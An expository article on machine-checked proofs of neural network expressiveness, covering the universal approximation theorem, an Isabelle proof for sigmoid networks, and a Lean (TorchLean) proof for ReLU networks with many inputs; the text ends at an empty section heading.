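# Machine-checked proofs of the expressiveness of neural networks, and what they guarantee

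## What does it mean to prove that neural networks are expressive?

The expressiveness of a neural network architecture is the range of functions that networks of that design can compute or approximate for some choice of their weights, which are adjustable numbers. Mathematicians have proved expressiveness theorems since the late 1980s. In the past ten years, a few researchers have also written such proofs in proof assistants, programs that check every step of a mathematical argument. In *Formal Analysis of the Sigmoid Function*, Bryant, Woodcock and Foster (2025) call a machine-checked account of expressiveness a "core prerequisite for trustworthy AI". To judge how much trust it can support, we need to distinguish a theorem about what some network could do from a theorem about a particular network that somebody has trained and wants to use.

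### Networks, weights and layers

A feedforward network turns a list of input numbers into one or more output numbers through a series of layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function of one variable, the activation function, to the total. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) writes one layer as σ(Wx + b), where x is the list of incoming numbers, W the table of weights, b the list of biases and σ the activation function. The output of each layer is the input of the next.

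The architecture fixes the number of layers, the number of units in each and the activation function. Training sets the weights: a program adjusts them step by step until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. (The word "weights" usually takes in the biases too.)

Width is the number of units in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. Authors count layers differently. Bryant and colleagues describe a network with one hidden layer (a layer of units between the input and the output) as having "a single layer". In *Depth Separation for Neural Networks under Gaussian Measure*, Bortolotto, Ganacim and Oliveira (2026) say the same network has depth 2, because they also count the output layer.

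Two activation functions matter most here. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is max(x, 0), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), rises smoothly, approaching 0 as x goes to −∞ and 1 as x goes to +∞. Mathematicians call any function with those two limits sigmoidal, whatever its shape in between. Without an activation function, extra layers would add nothing, because W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ equals (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂), which is a single layer of weighted sums.

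### A worked example

Three ReLU units and one input are enough to show where the expressive power comes from. Consider

relu(x) − 2 relu(x − 1) + relu(x − 2).

The three units have biases 0, −1 and −2, and the output adds them with weights 1, −2 and 1. When x is below 0, all three units give 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first is active, so the output is x. Between 1 and 2, the first two are active, and the output is x − 2(x − 1), or 2 − x. Beyond 2, all three are active and their weighted sum is 0. The graph is therefore a triangular bump between 0 and 2, with a peak of height 1 at x = 1.

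Other weights give a bump of any height and width in any place. To approximate a continuous curve f over an interval, we can place grid points at spacing h and centre a triangular bump on each one, with its peak on the curve and its base ending at the two neighbouring grid points. Between two neighbouring grid points only two bumps are non-zero, and their sum is the straight line from one point of the curve to the next, so the network's output is a chain of line segments that approximates f.

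The height of the line at any point lies between the values of f at the two nearest grid points, so if f changes by less than ε over every distance up to h, the network is within ε of f everywhere on the interval. For every ε > 0, a continuous function on a closed bounded interval has such an h. For x² between 0 and 1, the error is at most h²/4, or 0.0025 when h = 0.1. Bortolotto and colleagues derive the h²/4 bound for the same approximation as a step in a much harder proof. The eleven bumps need at most 13 hidden units because neighbouring bumps share their corners.

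### Exact, uniform and average agreement

The joined-up lines touch the parabola only at the grid points. Adding units would not make the match exact, because the graph of any ReLU network with one input consists of finitely many straight pieces, and a parabola has no straight piece. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, remarks that exact representation of a given continuous function "is asking for too much". Kolmogorov had shown that sums and compositions of functions of one variable can represent every continuous function of several variables exactly, but his construction uses several different one-variable functions, while an ordinary network uses a single fixed activation function.

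Most theorems guarantee only approximation. In the strong version, uniform approximation, the network stays within ε of the target at every point of the region. The weak version, approximation on average, limits the mean squared error over the region or over some probability distribution of inputs. A network can have a small average error and still be far from the target at some points. Suppose the target is 0 on the whole interval from 0 to 1, and a network matches it except for one triangular spike of height 1 and total width 0.002. The root-mean-square error is about 0.026, but the largest error is 1.

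Zhao concludes that an approximation that is good on average may behave poorly in regions of negligible probability. Cybenko found the same problem in classification. A yes-or-no rule jumps at its boundary, which a continuous network cannot do, so the network gets some points near the boundary wrong. Cybenko proved that a suitable network can make the total volume of misclassified points arbitrarily small, but added that the result "does not guarantee their location". For a single closed region, Cybenko could confine the errors to a thin shell just outside it. Assurance about a particular input requires a local result like this one, or a uniform bound.

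### The universal approximation theorem

The best-known result about expressiveness concerns uniform approximation by networks with one hidden layer. Let K be a closed bounded region in the space of inputs and σ a suitable activation function. Then:

for every continuous function f on K and every ε > 0, there exist a number of units m and weights a₁, …, aₘ, w₁, …, wₘ, b₁, …, bₘ such that, for every x in K,

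|a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ) − f(x)| < ε.

Here wⱼ·x is the weighted sum of the inputs that the j-th unit forms. The number of units and the weights come after f and ε in the statement, so they may depend on both. A more irregular target function or a tighter tolerance may therefore require a far larger network. Cybenko states that the result holds provided that there is no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights.

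Three proofs of universal approximation appeared in 1989. Cybenko's covers every continuous sigmoidal activation function, for inputs in the unit cube. Funahashi independently proved the theorem for activation functions that are continuous, bounded, increasing and not constant, as Berzal recounts in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026). Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved it for increasing sigmoidal functions. In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) then showed that, under mild conditions on its discontinuities, an activation function gives universal approximation if and only if it is not a polynomial.

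Polynomial activations fail because if σ has degree k, any sum of such units is a polynomial of degree at most k, however many units there are, and polynomials of a fixed degree cannot closely approximate every curve. ReLU qualifies because it is not a polynomial, though it did not meet the earlier conditions because it is unbounded. Leshno and colleagues also showed that biases are necessary in general. For example, sums of terms sin(wx) without a bias are odd functions, and no odd function comes close to cos x on [−1, 1].

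Cybenko's proof shows that good weights exist but does not produce them. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that sums of sigmoidal units cannot approximate some continuous function on the cube arbitrarily closely. Standard results in functional analysis then supply a non-zero signed measure, which spreads positive and negative mass over the cube, such that every unit integrates to zero against it. Large weights turn a sigmoidal curve into something close to a sharp step, so the total mass on either side of any plane is also zero. Cybenko deduced from this that the Fourier transform of the measure vanishes, so the measure itself is zero, which is a contradiction.

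### Proof assistants

A proof assistant, or interactive theorem prover, is a program in which people or AI systems write definitions, a formal statement of a theorem, and a proof. A small core, the kernel, checks each step of the proof against the rules of a fixed logic. The rest of the system helps to find proofs, and an error there cannot by itself let a false proof through. In Isabelle, for instance, the tool Sledgehammer picks a few hundred possibly relevant lemmas, passes them to external automatic provers, and translates any proofs they find into text that Isabelle can check. Bortolotto and colleagues wrote their proofs with help from two large language models, Claude Fable and GPT Sol, and the kernel checks such proofs like any others. It does not check whether the formal statement expresses the intended claim, and Bortolotto and colleagues audited their statements themselves.

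Isabelle/HOL, Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are the systems that matter for neural networks. They differ mainly in their logic. Isabelle/HOL uses classical higher-order logic, in which a type, such as "real number" or "list of real numbers", cannot depend on an ordinary variable n. Isabelle's standard libraries encoded the dimensions of matrices in types, but the proof in *A Formal Proof of the Expressiveness of Deep Learning* (2018) needed dimensions that could vary like any other number, so Bentkamp, Blanchette and Klakow had to extend other libraries. Lean and Rocq allow types that depend on values. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026), a Lean framework for neural networks, uses this to make the shape of a block of data part of its type, so a network whose layers do not fit together fails the type check before anyone tries to prove anything about it. Lean is also a practical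 programming language, so users can define a network, run it and reason about it in the same file. For theorems about real functions, these differences affect how much work the proof takes more than what it proves.

Universal approximation theorems have had paper proofs since 1989, and Bryant and colleagues argue for formalising them because of the form of those proofs. The classical proofs are in prose and may leave assumptions implicit, many of them produce no weights, and verification software cannot easily build on them. A formal proof has to list its hypotheses, and other formal proofs can then cite it. Doubt about the theorems' truth is the weakest reason to formalise them, since several mathematicians have proved universal approximation by different routes. Formalisation can also improve the mathematics. Bentkamp and colleagues reorganised a published proof before they formalised it,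 and the new arrangement gave a stronger theorem. The benefit is more direct for new results. Bortolotto and colleagues had Lean check every theorem and lemma in their paper, so a reader can concentrate on the statements.

### Two logical forms

Write N(θ, x) for the output of a network with weights θ on input x. An expressiveness theorem of the universal kind has this form:

for every target f and every tolerance ε, there exist weights θ such that, for every input x in the region, |N(θ, x) − f(x)| < ε.

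A guarantee about a trained network has another:

for these weights θ, every input x in this region satisfies a stated property of x and N(θ, x).

The guaranteed property might be that a controller's output stays between two limits, or that small changes to a picture leave its label unchanged. Such a guarantee covers every input in a region, as an expressiveness theorem does. But whoever proves an expressiveness theorem may choose the weights, while a guarantee must be proved for weights that are already fixed, usually by training.

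The triangular bump shows how little one form constrains the other. With weights 1, −2 and 1, the output lies between 0 and 1 for every real x. If the −2 becomes −1.9, a small error for a training program, the output beyond x = 2 is 0.1x − 0.1, which exceeds 1 for every x greater than 11, so the guarantee no longer holds. The universal approximation theorem still holds because it never referred to either set of weights.

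Leshno and colleagues wrote that their paper "does not concern learning". They asked what networks can do if we are free to choose the weights, the thresholds and the activation function. Berzal adds that the classical theorems leave open how many units a given accuracy needs, whether training will find the right weights, and whether a network trained on finite data will do well on new data. Other tools check statements about networks with fixed weights. George and colleagues mention Reluplex and Marabou, which turn a question about a network into a constraint-solving problem, and methods that propagate bounds on the inputs through the layers. These results hold only for the weights that were checked, so a retrained network must be checked again.

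### Timeline of the formal proofs

- **2016–2017, Isabelle/HOL.** Bentkamp (2016), in *An Isabelle Formalization of the Expressiveness of Deep Learning*, a master's thesis, formalised a theorem on networks of sums and products: apart from exceptional choices of weights, a shallow network must be exponentially larger to express what a deep one does. A conference paper followed in 2017 and a longer journal version in 2018.
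- **2025, Isabelle/HOL.** In May Bryant, Woodcock and Foster (2025), in *The Sigmoid Function and the Universal Approximation Theorem*, published a machine-checked proof of universal approximation for sigmoidal networks with one input. Their article on it came out in December.
- **2026, Lean.** George and colleagues released TorchLean in February. In October Bortolotto and colleagues published a checked proof that ReLU networks with one hidden layer and limited weights need exponentially many units to approximate, on average, certain functions that networks with two hidden layers approximate at moderate size.

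## What does the machine-checked proof for sigmoid networks show?

Bryant and colleagues formalised universal approximation in Isabelle/HOL for the simplest case, functions of a single number. Their proof is in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public library of Isabelle developments, and follows a pen-and-paper argument that Danilo Costarelli and Renato Spigler published in 2013. Unlike Cybenko's proof, it shows how to construct the network, although Isabelle has checked less of that construction than the paper suggests.

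### The formal statement

The theorem assumes that the activation function σ is bounded and sigmoidal, that the target f is continuous on an interval [a, b] with a < b, and that the tolerance ε is positive. Then there exist a whole number N > 0 and a real number w > 0 such that, for every x in [a, b],

|f(a)·σ(w(x − x₀)) + Σ (f(xₖ) − f(xₖ₋₁))·σ(w(x − xₖ)) − f(x)| < ε.

The sum runs from k = 2 to k = N + 1, where xₖ = a + (k − 1)(b − a)/N. The points from x₁ = a to the last point, b, divide the interval into N equal steps, and x₀ lies one step to the left of a.

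Every term of the form σ(w(x − xₖ)) is a hidden unit with input weight w and bias −wxₖ. The sum has N units and f(a) needs one more, so the network has N + 1 in all. They share one w, which sets how steeply they rise, and differ only in where they rise. The output weights are f(a) and the differences between values of f at neighbouring grid points.

Once N and w are known, the formula fixes every bias and output weight, using f only at the N + 1 grid points from a to b. This is more specific than the general universal approximation theorem, which shows only that suitable weights exist.

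The theorem places weak conditions on σ, which must be bounded and tend to 0 on the left and 1 on the right, but need not be continuous or increasing. The boundedness condition excludes only some discontinuous functions, because a continuous function with these two limits is always bounded. Bryant and colleagues also proved that the step function, which is 0 for negative numbers and 1 from zero upwards, is sigmoidal, so the theorem covers networks of simple threshold units. Cybenko's theorem requires a continuous σ but allows many inputs, while this one allows only a single input. The machine-checked theorem does not cover ReLU, which is unbounded, or the hyperbolic tangent, another common activation function, whose limit on the left is −1. It is easy to extend the result to the hyperbolic tangent, because the Isabelle entry contains the identity tanh x = 2σ(2x) − 1 for the standard sigmoid,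 which turns each sigmoid unit into a tanh unit plus a constant.

A large part of the entry is about the standard sigmoid. Bryant and colleagues proved that it is strictly increasing and infinitely differentiable, and they gave a formula for its n-th derivative as a polynomial in σ. The second derivative, for example, is σ − 3σ² + 2σ³. The coefficients involve Stirling numbers, which count the ways to split a set into groups. The approximation theorem needs only the two limits and the bound, so it uses none of these results.

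### Building a staircase

The construction is easiest to see with the step function in place of σ. On the interval from 0 to 1 with N = 4, the grid is −0.25, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1. For the target f(x) = 1 + x², the unit at −0.25 has output weight f(0) = 1 and is switched on over the whole interval. The other four units, at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, have output weights 0.0625, 0.1875, 0.3125 and 0.4375, which are the increases in f from the previous grid point.

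As x increases, it passes the units one at a time, and each unit adds its difference to the output. For example, between 0.5 and 0.75 the output is 1 + 0.0625 + 0.1875 = 1.25, which is f(0.5). The network's graph is a staircase that meets the curve at each grid point and stays flat until the next one, while the curve moves away. The error is largest just to the left of 1, where it is almost 0.4375. A finer grid makes the steps lower and the error smaller.

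A sigmoid with a large w is nearly a step. Bryant and colleagues made this precise in a lemma. For any tolerance and any margin h > 0, every sufficiently large w makes a unit's output within the tolerance of 1 at all points at least h to the right of its centre, and within the tolerance of 0 at all points at least h to the left. To prove the right side, note that σ tends to 1, so it stays within the tolerance of 1 beyond some number T, and any w with wh ≥ T is large enough. The left side works the same way. The lemma does not cover points closer to the centre than h, where the main proof relies only on σ being bounded.

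### The two parts of the error

Write M for the largest value of |f| on the interval and S for the least upper bound of |σ|. The proof begins by choosing a small number

η = ε / (M + 2S + 2).

Because f is uniformly continuous on the interval, there is a distance δ such that f changes by less than η between any two points closer together than δ. The proof then sets

N = ⌊max(3, 2(b − a)/δ, 1/η)⌋ + 1,

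where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This makes two grid steps together shorter than δ, and it makes 1/N smaller than η. Finally the lemma, with tolerance 1/N and with the grid step as the margin h, supplies w.

For a point x between neighbouring grid points xᵢ and xᵢ₊₁, Bryant and colleagues compared the network with an intermediate function L. This function keeps the true values of the two units at xᵢ and xᵢ₊₁, and replaces every other unit by 1 if it lies to the left of x and by 0 if it lies to the right. The total error is at most the distance from the network to L plus the distance from L to f.

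The first distance comes from the distant units, which are all at least one grid step away from x. Each distant unit in the sum has an output weight smaller than η and differs from its limit by less than 1/N, so it contributes less than η/N. There are at most N of these units, so together they contribute less than η. The unit for f(a) also differs from its limit by less than 1/N, so it contributes at most |f(a)|/N, which is at most Mη. The construction places this unit one step outside the interval because at x₁ = a it would still be in the middle of its rise when x is near a. In total, the distant units therefore contribute less than (M + 1)η.

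For the second distance, the steps in L to the left of x add up to f(a) + (f(x₂) − f(x₁)) + … + (f(xᵢ₋₁) − f(xᵢ₋₂)), where everything cancels except f(xᵢ₋₁). That grid point is at most two steps from x, so f(xᵢ₋₁) is within η of f(x). Wherever the two nearby units are in their rise, each has an output weight smaller than η and a value of at most S, so together they add at most 2Sη. The second distance is therefore below (2S + 1)η, and the two bounds sum to (M + 2S + 2)η, which is ε. In the first two grid intervals, there are too few units to the left of x for this definition of L, so the proof repeats the argument with a slightly different definition.

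### Why the proof takes 1,350 lines

The argument takes two pages on paper, but the Isabelle proof is about 1,350 lines long. Bryant and colleagues report that roughly two thirds of it goes into the two bounds, and much of that is case analysis. They wanted a strict inequality for the distant part, but a strict inequality between two sums fails when neither has any terms, since both are then 0. The left-hand sum has no distant units when x is in the first two grid intervals, and the right-hand sum has none when x is in the last. The condition N > 3 ensures that the left-hand and right-hand sums are never both empty. The proof also treats separately the terms in which a unit has reached its limit exactly, as happens with the step function.

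Bryant and colleagues write that this made the proof longer than they had expected. They could have avoided the extra length, because the local part is already strictly below its bound. "At most" would therefore have been enough for the distant part, and an empty sum satisfies "at most" without special treatment. The number of lines therefore reflects the chosen approach more than the difficulty of the theorem.

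The formal proof is more reliable than the printed proof in small ways. For example, the paper's first formula for the distant part starts the right-hand sum at k = i + 1, which would count one of the two nearby units as distant. The Isabelle proof and the paper's later lines start it at k = i + 2.

Larger errors in prose proofs can go unnoticed for decades. Wang (2025), in *A Note on Cybenko's Universal Approximation Theorem*, found one near the end of Cybenko's 1989 argument. To show that the Fourier transform of the signed measure is zero, Cybenko approximated sine and cosine by finite combinations of steps, uniformly over the whole real line. This is impossible because a finite combination of steps is constant far from the origin, while sine keeps oscillating between −1 and 1. Wang suspected that the gap might have no repair along the lines of the original proof, but there is a short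 one. The inputs come from the unit cube, so for fixed weights their weighted sum stays within a bounded interval, where steps can approximate sine and cosine as closely as we like. Cybenko's theorem therefore still holds. A proof assistant would have rejected the faulty step, and Cybenko would have had to add the missing argument. The Isabelle proof does not check Cybenko's argument, since it takes another route and covers only networks with one input.

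### The worked example

To show that the recipe gives actual numbers, Bryant and colleagues applied it to the function

f(x) = |x − 0.3| + 0.3 sin(6πx) + 0.2x(1 − x)

on the interval from 0 to 1, with the standard sigmoid and ε = 0.01. The three terms are at most 0.7, 0.3 and 0.05 in size, so M is at most 1.05, and S is 1. This gives η = 0.01/5.05, or about 0.00198.

They chose δ using a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that |f(x) − f(y)| is at most L|x − y|. The slopes of the three terms are at most 1, 1.8π and 0.2, so L = 6.855 is large enough, and δ = η/L is about 0.000289. They arrived at N = 6,925. For the standard sigmoid, they derived the condition that the slope w must satisfy w ≥ ln(N − 1)/h, where h is the grid step 1/N. With this N, w must be at least 61,236.04, which they rounded up to 61,237.

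The paper's value of N, 6,925, is one too high. The largest of the three quantities in the formula is 2L/η, which is 6,923.4. Rounding down and adding 1 gives N = 6,924, and hence 6,925 units. The error appears to come from rounding η to 0.00198 too early, which gives the paper's figure of 505.05 for 1/η instead of the exact 505, and raises N to 6,925. It is harmless, because every condition that the proof places on N also holds for the larger number. The machine-checked proof does not cover this example, which is in an appendix to the paper and not in the Isabelle entry.

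The count is also far higher than the function requires. In the lecture notes *Universal Approximation*, Sutherland (2025) proves that ⌈L/ε⌉ threshold units (L/ε rounded up) are enough for any function on [0, 1] with Lipschitz constant L. For this example that is 686 units, about a tenth as many. The machine-checked proof needs about ten times more because two grid steps have to fit into δ, which doubles the count, and because it divides the tolerance among several sources of error, which makes η 5.05 times smaller than ε. Sutherland adds that the network can be even narrower if it has a new step only where the function has changed by more than ε. The total rise and fall of the example is at most 4.7, so about 470 steps are enough.

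Other activation functions do better still. The chain of line segments from the ReLU construction has an error of at most h²/8 times the target's largest second derivative in absolute value, where h is the width of a segment. Away from the corner at 0.3, that derivative is at most 107 in absolute value. With 40 segments, two of which meet at the corner, the error is below 0.0084, and 41 ReLU units produce that chain.

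The recipe also depends on features of f other than its shape. Adding 100 to the example function makes it no harder to approximate, and changing one output weight would raise the network's output by 100 as well. But M rises to 101.05, η shrinks accordingly, and the formula gives an N of about 144,000. The proof bounds the error of the unit for f(a) by making N large, although a steeper slope would have bounded it without extra units.

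Bryant and colleagues object to the common remark that the universal approximation theorem is merely existential and gives no number of units. Their proof does give a sufficient number, which for a Lipschitz function and a small ε is about 2(b − a)L(M + 2S + 2)/ε. Halving the tolerance therefore halves η and doubles the network. They also acknowledge that fewer units might do, so the number is only an upper bound on the number needed, and it depends on the method of proof. The steep slope and large biases also matter once a computer rounds the arithmetic. With w = 61,237, each unit climbs from almost 0 to almost 1 over a distance of about 0.0003, and the biases are as large as the slope.

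### In what sense is the proof constructive?

Bryant and colleagues call their proof constructive and write that it "yields executable witnesses" for use in verified AI systems. The witnesses are the objects that exist according to the theorem, namely the number N, the slope w and the network they determine.

In approximation theory, a constructive proof builds the approximating function. Sutherland's notes use the word this way. They list the staircase under constructive proofs and contrast it with a proof from the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a general result about which families of functions can approximate every continuous function. That proof shows that sums of exponential units suffice, then replaces each exponential with sigmoidal units, but it never gives a number of units. The Isabelle proof is constructive by this standard. Its formal statement even contains a good part of the construction,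 namely the formulas for the biases and the output weights.

Logicians mean something stricter. In constructive logic, a proof that a number exists has to contain a method for computing it. Isabelle/HOL has a classical logic, in which a proof may show that a number exists without providing any way to find it, and Bryant and colleagues rely on this repeatedly:

- The definition of η contains the least upper bounds of |f| and |σ|. These exist for any bounded function, but there is no general method for computing them.
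- The distance δ comes from a library theorem on uniform continuity, which asserts only that some suitable δ exists.
- The slope w comes from the limits of σ, and the definition of a limit does not include how fast σ approaches it.
- The case analysis distinguishes between numbers that are exactly zero and numbers that are not. No program can always decide this from decimal approximations, because the first non-zero digit may be further along than it has looked.

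Under the theorem's hypotheses, a program that can only evaluate f could not find δ, because it obtains finitely many values and a continuous function may have a narrow spike between any two of them. It needs further information, such as a Lipschitz constant. If it also has upper bounds for |f| and |σ| and a rate at which σ approaches its limits, it can calculate every step. The worked example supplies exactly these data, but the general theorem does not assume them. Bryant and colleagues derived the formulas δ = η/L and w = ln(N − 1)/h on paper only.

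The claim about executable witnesses is therefore too strong for the published entry, which has no function that takes a target and a tolerance and returns N and w. Both are local names inside the proof, so another Isabelle proof that cites the theorem can use only the fact that they exist. The theorem alone does not establish that a larger N or a steeper slope would also work, although its proof shows both. The only command in the entry that computes something prints the grid for N = 4. LeanDojo's *Approximation Theory*, part of TorchLean's documentation, classes universal approximation as "an existence theorem over a function class", which also describes this theorem.

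A version of the theorem that gives explicit formulas for N and w could also be proved. It would assume that f has Lipschitz constant L and that |f| is at most M, and conclude that the resulting network stays within ε of f. The existing proof contains most of the steps. To run the network, a user would also need a verified approximation of the exponential function, because eˣ is irrational for every nonzero rational x and a computer cannot store it exactly.

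Some researchers want more than formulas. In *A Universal Uniform Approximation Theorem for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm proved on paper that a single fixed recurrent network, which feeds its own output back into itself, can approximate any computable function to any precision when its initial input contains an encoding of that function. The network itself computes the approximation from the description of the target. With the Isabelle theorem, a person has to work out the approximation, using facts about f that the theorem does not provide. The theorem also involves no training, although Bryant and colleagues comment that a network can "learn" f in this way.

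### The claim to be first

The abstract of the Isabelle entry calls the work "the first fully verified end-to-end proof" of the theorem in a higher-order proof assistant. In the paper, Bryant and colleagues claim more cautiously that it is, "to our knowledge", the first fully mechanised, constructive proof in a major proof assistant.

The other formalisations support the view that the sigmoid proof is the first machine-checked proof of universal approximation. Bentkamp's Isabelle theorem is nine years older, but it does not establish universal approximation. In 2023, Aleksandrov and Völlinger formalised piecewise affine activation functions, such as ReLU, in Rocq. Their work provides a way to represent networks in a proof assistant, not a proof of universal approximation.

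The closest Lean result to the Isabelle entry of 23 May 2025 came seven months later. *Ridge Function Approximation Theorem Formalization* (Leorasz, 2025), posted on the Lean community's forum on 31 December, presents a proof that sums of ridge functions can approximate every continuous function on a closed bounded region. A ridge function has many inputs but depends on only one weighted sum of them. The ridge functions in such a sum may have different shapes, whereas the units of a network share one activation function, so the result is a step towards the theorem of Leshno and colleagues but not yet a statement about networks. Two experienced Lean users replied that the code lacked the project files and the record of the Lean version that others would need to run it. Leorasz's companion project, *uat_proof*, is meant to prove the full theorem, and its first step is complete. George and colleagues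 released their Lean proof for ReLU networks with TorchLean in February 2026, nine months after the Isabelle entry.

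## Do the proofs cover networks with many inputs?

The Isabelle theorem covers networks with one input, but a network that classifies pictures may have thousands. George and colleagues' Lean proof covers any number of inputs by reducing the problem to the one-input case. It gives no upper bound on the size of the network, which can become enormous when there are many inputs.

### From one input to many

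A hidden unit with d inputs computes σ(w·x + b), which is a ridge function, since it depends on x only through the weighted sum w·x. The directions w have to mix the inputs. Suppose we try to approximate the product x₁x₂ on the unit square by a sum F = g(x₁) + h(x₂), where g and h can be any functions at all. Then F(0,0) − F(1,0) − F(0,1) + F(1,1) is always 0, while the same combination for the product is 1. The errors at the four corners must make up the difference, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more. With slanted directions the problem disappears, because

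x₁x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4,

which is exactly a sum of two ridge functions.

The textbook argument for all continuous functions uses the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which concerns collections of continuous functions on a closed bounded region K. If a collection contains the constants, is closed under sums, constant multiples and products, and separates points, then its functions can uniformly approximate any continuous function on K as closely as we like. Separating points means that for any two different points, some function in the collection has different values there.

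ReLU networks with one hidden layer do not qualify, because the product of two ReLU units is curved and no such network computes it exactly. Finite sums of exponentials c·e^(w·x) do qualify:

- The product of e^(u·x) and e^(v·x) is e^((u+v)·x), which is another exponential of the same kind.
- Setting w = 0 gives the constants.
- If x and y are different points, then w = x − y makes w·x larger than w·y by |x − y|², so e^(w·x) and e^(w·y) differ.

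Some sum of exponentials c₁e^(w₁·x) + … + cₙe^(wₙ·x) is therefore within ε/2 of the target on K. Each exponential is a ridge function, and t = wⱼ·x stays in a bounded interval for x in K. On that interval, a one-input network can approximate eᵗ within δ. Substituting wⱼ·x for t turns each of its units relu(at + b) into relu(awⱼ·x + b), a unit with d inputs. All these units fit in one hidden layer. If δ is less than ε/(2(|c₁| + … + |cₙ|)), replacing the exponentials with these networks adds an error of less than ε/2, so the total error is below ε.

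The second half of this argument works for any activation function with a one-input theorem. It would extend the Isabelle result for sigmoidal functions to d inputs, although the published entry does not include this extension.

### The theorem in Lean

George and colleagues prove the universal approximation theorem for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, on every compact (closed and bounded) set in d-dimensional space, with no further hypotheses. The theorem is about exact arithmetic, and separate theorems deal with rounding. TorchLean's documentation sometimes calls these networks two-layer because it counts the output layer.

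The Lean proof uses polynomials instead of exponentials. In TorchLean's *Universal approximation (nD, Stone–Weierstrass, Tensor vectors)*, the functions that separate points are the coordinates x₁, …, x_d, which generate the polynomials through sums and products. This file does not prove the classical theorem for neural networks, as noted there, but the library does so in another file, *ReLU approximation on compact sets (nD)*.

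This route has an extra difficulty, since a product of coordinates such as x₁x₂x₃ is not a ridge function. The proof deals with it by a polarization identity, which generalises the formula for x₁x₂ above. For any numbers u₁, …, uₖ,

Σ ε₁⋯εₖ (ε₁u₁ + … + εₖuₖ)ᵏ = 2ᵏ k! u₁⋯uₖ,

where the sum runs over all 2ᵏ ways to choose each sign εᵢ as +1 or −1. To see why, expand the k-th power into products of k factors. If a product leaves out some uᵢ, flipping εᵢ reverses its sign in the sum, so such products cancel in pairs. The only survivors contain every uᵢ exactly once. There are k! of them for each choice of signs, all with a plus sign.

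Every term on the left is a power of a weighted sum, and so a ridge function. On an interval from −R to R, the function tᵏ has Lipschitz constant kRᵏ⁻¹, so TorchLean's one-input theorem applies to it. Lemmas about sums and multiples of approximable functions then extend the result to monomials, polynomials and finally all continuous functions. With exponentials, the proof would not have needed the polarization identity, because sums of exponentials are already sums of ridge functions.

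The one-input theorem in TorchLean assumes that the target function is Lipschitz. LeanDojo's guide to the library omits this condition and states the theorem for every function f from [a, b] to the real numbers. That version is false because a ReLU network is continuous and so cannot uniformly approximate a function with a jump to arbitrary accuracy. Lean checked only the code, which includes the condition. The restriction doesn't weaken the d-input theorem, which needs the one-input result only for powers. With d = 1, the d-input theorem covers every continuous function on an interval, whether or not it is Lipschitz.

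George and colleagues are still developing TorchLean. *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, the project's overview from November 2026, describes a code base of four libraries, with the proofs about networks in TorchLean.NN.

### The route through ridge functions

Leshno and colleagues' 1993 theorem is more general because it is not limited to ReLU. Their proof also uses ridge functions to reduce d inputs to one. This reduction relies mainly on a result about sums of ridge functions, which Leorasz formalised in Lean. Leorasz also planned lemmas to show that particular sets Ω of directions that the ridge functions may use are "valid".

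The one-input case still has to be proved. For a smooth activation function σ, the proof uses difference quotients. The quotient (σ((w + h)x + b) − σ(wx + b))/h is a sum of two units, and as h shrinks it approaches the derivative of σ(wx + b) with respect to w. Repeating this k times and setting w = 0 gives xᵏσ⁽ᵏ⁾(b), where σ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th derivative. If σ is not a polynomial, some b makes σ⁽ᵏ⁾(b) non-zero, so networks can approximate xᵏ and therefore every polynomial. Activation functions that are not smooth need further steps.

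In June 2026, Leorasz's repository for the full theorem still lacked the second step. Leorasz also offered the ridge-function result to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of formal mathematics, but by the end of February the discussion had not progressed beyond the request for the missing project files.

### How the cost grows with the number of inputs

The d-input theorem shows that a width exists but gives no formula for it. The Stone–Weierstrass theorem supplies a polynomial of unknown degree, and even a polynomial of degree 10 in 10 variables can have 184,756 monomials.

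For one input, Lean has checked a definite number. In TorchLean's *Universal approximation (1D, explicit rate)*, a function on [a, b] with Lipschitz constant L > 0 needs at most

⌈2L(b − a)/ε⌉ + 1

The formula gives a number of ReLU units that is enough for an error below ε. For Bryant and colleagues' example function, with L = 6.855 and ε = 0.01, it gives 1,372 units, while their own construction uses 6,925. Adding 100 to the function does not change the number of units, because the value f(a) goes into the output bias. The formal statement also includes the width, so other Lean proofs can use it, which the Isabelle theorem does not allow. The formula still gives more units than necessary. A chain of line segments of width h has an error of at most Lh/2 for such a function, so 343 units would be enough.

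The natural extension to d inputs is a grid. Suppose f changes by at most L times the largest change in any one coordinate. If we cut the unit cube into cells with sides of length ε/L, f varies by at most ε within each cell, so one value per cell is enough to approximate f to within ε. There are (L/ε)ᵈ cells. With L/ε = 100, that is 100 cells for one input, 10,000 for two and 10²⁰ for ten. Storing a four-byte number for each cell in the ten-input case would take 400 million terabytes.

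A network can reproduce this grid with two hidden layers. For each cell, the first layer forms d bumps, one per coordinate, each equal to 1 over the cell's range and 0 a little way outside it. The second layer adds the bumps, subtracts d − 1 and applies ReLU. The result is 1 inside the cell and 0 outside, except in a thin margin. According to Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, such a network has on the order of (1/δ)ᵈ units for cells of side δ. Their theorem bounds only the average error. To get a bound that holds at every point, Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, uses overlapping bumps that add up to 1 everywhere, together with deeper networks that carry out multiplications. Ye's grid with N steps per side has (N + 1)ᵈ points, so its size also grows exponentially with d.

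### Can a cleverer network avoid the grid?

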